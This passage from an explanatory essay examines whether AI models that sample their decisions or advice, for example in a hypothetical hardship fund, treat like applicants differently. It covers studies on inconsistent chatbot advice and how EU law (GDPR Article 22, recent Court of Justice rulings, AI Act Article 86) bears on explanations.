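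Real employers wouldn't divide up candidates so neatly, but they could get some of the benefit by valuing different things, like the hardship funds with different value profiles. One might care most about experience, another about references, and a third about a practical test. Each could explain its rejections, unlike an employer that draws lots.

The variety doesn't have to match the human spread. The five fixed rules work whether human recruiters would split 60/40 or 90/10 on type A. Matching recruiters' decisions can even preserve systemic exclusion. If 95% of recruiters would reject a candidate because of a foreign name, five models that each sampled at the human rate would all reject that candidate 77% of the time. Sampling at the human rate most helps candidates whom recruiters disagree about, and they were the least likely to be rejected by every human recruiter.

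An employer can't measure systemic exclusion from its own records, because they don't show what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere. American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the government only as anonymous totals, so officials can't use the reports to follow one person from firm to firm. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies look into obtaining data from the vendors, which may hold results for the same person from many employers.

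## Does it matter whether the model decides or advises?

A model's use is allocative if its answer determines who gets a benefit or burden, and advisory if its answer informs a person who then decides. The pymetrics case suggests that advice can also end up determining the outcome. Formally, pymetrics only advised employers, but they were unlikely to consider anyone it hadn't recommended.

### Who can complain of unlike treatment

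If the hardship fund's model samples its decisions and the software sends out the letters, the fund may pay Anna and refuse Ben on the same facts. Ben can then complain that the fund treated like cases differently.

Now suppose the model advises an assessor to pay Anna and refuse Ben. Nothing has happened to either of them yet, but the assessor has a complaint, because she asked the same question twice and got opposite answers. If she notices and pays both, Ben has lost nothing. If she follows the advice both times, Ben has the same complaint as before, and it is still against the fund, which chose to let its staff rely on the model.

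People also ask for advice about their own lives. Two people with the same values and history might ask whether to lend money to a brother and get opposite answers. The model hasn't given one of them anything it denied the other, so it would be odd for either to feel cheated. But each may mistake a random answer for a considered one.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, treat inconsistent answers to the same question as a defect, pointing out that we would doubt a professional whose answers changed from day to day. They accept that advice may vary with relevant facts, such as a student's goals or a patient's other illnesses, but not with the wording of the question. They want loan eligibility decisions to be the same for all equivalent requests. They propose training models to give equivalent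 questions answers with equal information content. That may not be enough, because two answers can be equally informative and still recommend opposite things.

### Does inconsistent advice change people's minds?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether people follow moral advice from a chatbot that gives inconsistent advice. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each. Because the wording varied, nobody can tell how much of the inconsistency came from random sampling.

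A week later, they recruited 1,851 Americans, who each read one of the six answers, then judged a version of the trolley problem. In one version, flipping a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some participants learned that the advice came from an AI chatbot, while others read that it came from a moral advisor.

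In both versions, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable if they had read an argument for it than if they had read one against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence. Advice from ChatGPT may have had a slightly weaker effect in the bridge version, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

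Participants also underestimated the effect of the advice on themselves. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it, but only 67% thought other people would have. The judgements participants said they would have made without advice still leaned towards the advice they had read. Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so these judgements should have been similar across groups if people could discount it.

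The analysis covers only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who hadn't taken in the advice could hardly act on it, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice was probably smaller.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions, including some unrelated to morality, about as much as expert advice did. But decisions that rested on negative emotions were especially resistant, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People with a greater fear of being wrong were more likely to follow advice from both ChatGPT and experts.

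These studies show that advice from a chatbot can change judgements, but they don't show how often an official would follow it. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study judged one imaginary case and bore no responsibility for the result. A caseworker might rely on a model less than they did because she knows the rules, or more because she has 80 files to finish. Both studies also used chatbots that are now several generations old.

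### Reporting the division instead of sampling from it

An adviser that can write more than one word doesn't need to pick a side. It could tell the fund's assessor that about 60% of her colleagues would pay this applicant because three months of arrears puts a family at risk of eviction, and that the other 40% would refuse because the family could repay the debt in instalments. It could give the same report for Anna and Ben, so the assessor would see the minority's view in both cases.

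Krügel and colleagues similarly would prefer chatbots to decline to take a moral stance and, ideally, to give the arguments on both sides with a caveat. But they note that everyday moral problems are subtle and a chatbot may not recognize one, so they recommend teaching users to ask for the opposing arguments themselves.

Training had already moved some models in this direction. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 with the chatbot that Meta made from it through alignment training. They asked each version 434 short questions on controversial topics, took five answers per question, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

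Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chatbot's presented both. The chatbot's answers were also about eleven times as long and varied less from sample to sample, with repeated answers to a question tending to fall into the same category. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. The model was small and is now old, but the finding shows that training can make answers both more repeatable and more inclusive when there is room for long answers.

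If the form has space for only one word, the model can't report how assessors would split. Suppose 60% of assessors would accept each application in one half of the fund's pool, and 95% would accept each application in the other half. If the model always gives the majority's answer, it advises "accept" every time, and the assessor learns nothing about which cases are contentious. If it samples at the assessors' rates, an "accept" raises the probability that the case is one of the easy ones only from 50% to 61%. With a box for a percentage, the model could give her the acceptance rate directly.

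Even a long answer can leave out the percentage. If an adviser gives both sides of every question without it, a 95/5 split looks like a 50/50 one, and the assessor may think a case is open when the fund's policy settles it. The percentage also has to be right. Models' answers to the Reddit dilemmas were often far from people's, so the fund should take the 60% from a survey of its assessors rather than from the model's guess.

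### When advice settles the outcome

Suppose the fund gives each of the 1,000 identical applications to a randomly chosen assessor, who has a view of her own but sees the model's advice before deciding. If the advice agrees with her, she acts on it. If it doesn't, she changes her mind some of the time. The results depend on how often she does so and on whether the model always gives the majority's answer or samples at 60%:

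| Disagreeing assessors who change their minds | Grants if the model always advises accepting | Grants if the model samples its advice | Decisions that match the sampled advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 52% |
| Half | 800 | 600 | 76% |
| Nine in ten | 960 | 600 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 100% |

If the model always advises accepting, the minority who would reject gradually lose their influence as assessors come to rely on the advice. Sampled advice doesn't change the expected total, because it pushes some assessors each way. But when nine in ten assessors defer to it, the model's random draw determines nearly every decision, so it makes little difference that the model is only advising.

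As the last column shows, 52% of assessors' decisions would match the model's advice by coincidence even if they ignored it, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they defer to it. Asking them how much the model influences them wouldn't help much either, because Krügel and colleagues' participants judged this badly. The fund could measure deference by having assessors record a provisional decision before they see the advice, and counting how often they change it.

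Advice can also affect the overall result because so many people receive it. A model that always advises accepting can add only about four grants to the 600 if one assessor in a hundred consults it, but 400 if they all do. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that people send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day, and suggests that any moral leaning it has could affect society as a whole. Sampling would prevent a uniform push in one direction, but would give individual users arbitrary advice. Reporting the division avoids that arbitrariness, though some readers may still defer to the side with more support.

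European law already treats some advice as a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case was about contracts, but its reasoning seems to cover a fund whose assessors almost always follow the model's recommendations.

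### The duty to give reasons

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. A fund that relied on a contract or on consent would at least have to let applicants give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

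The Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency had the duty to explain, although the phone company had turned her down. The information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

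The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

Suppose Ben asks the fund what would have had to be different for him to get a grant. If the model sampled his refusal at a 60% acceptance rate, nothing would, because the same application would have succeeded on six runs out of ten. The fund could explain his chance, for example by telling him that another month of arrears would have raised it to 75%. But the same explanation applies to Anna, who got a grant, so it doesn't explain why he was refused.

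A model that reasons before it answers would hide this problem. On a run that ends in refusal, it might write that three months of arrears falls short of serious hardship, and on a run that ends in a grant, that the same arrears are plainly serious. Ben's letter would contain a reason, and only someone who also had Anna's letter would see that the fund doesn't apply it to everyone. Ben's letter would arguably fail the Court's test too, because it would omit the random draw that was part of the procedure actually applied.

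The Court hasn't considered a model that samples its decisions. In its view, people have a right to an explanation mainly so that they can contest the decision, which counts against any argument a fund might make that an honest description of the draw is enough. Ben can contest a claim that his arrears are too small by showing that they aren't, but if the fund tells him that he lost a draw, he can contest only the use of a draw.

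To show that the fund treats like cases differently, Ben would also need to know what happened to other applicants. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the agency to release scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's. The Court of Justice ruled that an organization must hand protected information about other people to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person asking for it may see. A judge could therefore compare Ben's file with Anna's even if Ben never sees hers.

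The EU's AI Act covers more advisory use. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), applies to decisions an organization makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An assessor who refused Ben on sampled advice would have to explain the role of that advice. To be candid, she would also have to say that the model would have recommended a grant on most other runs.

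### Which of these rules apply now

An amendment to the AI Act, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

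Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. FPF (2026), a timeline from a privacy think tank, indicates that the Omnibus kept this date except for provisions with their own dates. The right to an explanation is therefore probably already in force. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and organizations may dispute how the right works before the other high-risk rules take effect.

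The GDPR may change too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it would no longer be treated as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and that none of the changes were law.

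### Benefits, burdens and punishments

These laws cover refusals of benefits as well as penalties, if the effect on the person is serious enough. But morally, it matters what the model is deciding or advising about, because disagreement among assessors has different implications in different cases.

When assessors disagree about whether to grant a benefit, the fund can set a rule for resolving the doubt. It could grant all contested applications, because a wrongful refusal may lead to an eviction while a wrongful grant costs a few hundred pounds. If money were short, it could instead pay only when nearly all assessors agree. Under either rule, Ben and Anna get the same answer and the fund has a reason to put in the letter.

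Some burdens, such as jury service and routine tax inspections, are suitable for a lottery. Somebody has to serve on the jury, and being picked for an inspection doesn't imply that the person has cheated. But an order to repay a grant depends on a finding that the person wasn't entitled to the money. If the fund sampled that finding, it would tell one family they owed £500 and another with the same facts that they owed nothing.

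Sampling is hardest to justify for punishment, and Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their case for lotteries. Suppose the fund accuses 1,000 recipients of fraud on identical evidence, and 60% of assessors find that evidence convincing. A model that matched this split would find about 600 recipients guilty. But if guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the doubts of 40% of trained assessors are a reason to clear all 1,000. Knowing about those doubts would also help a judge who asked the model for advice, and a one-word answer of "guilty" would conceal them.
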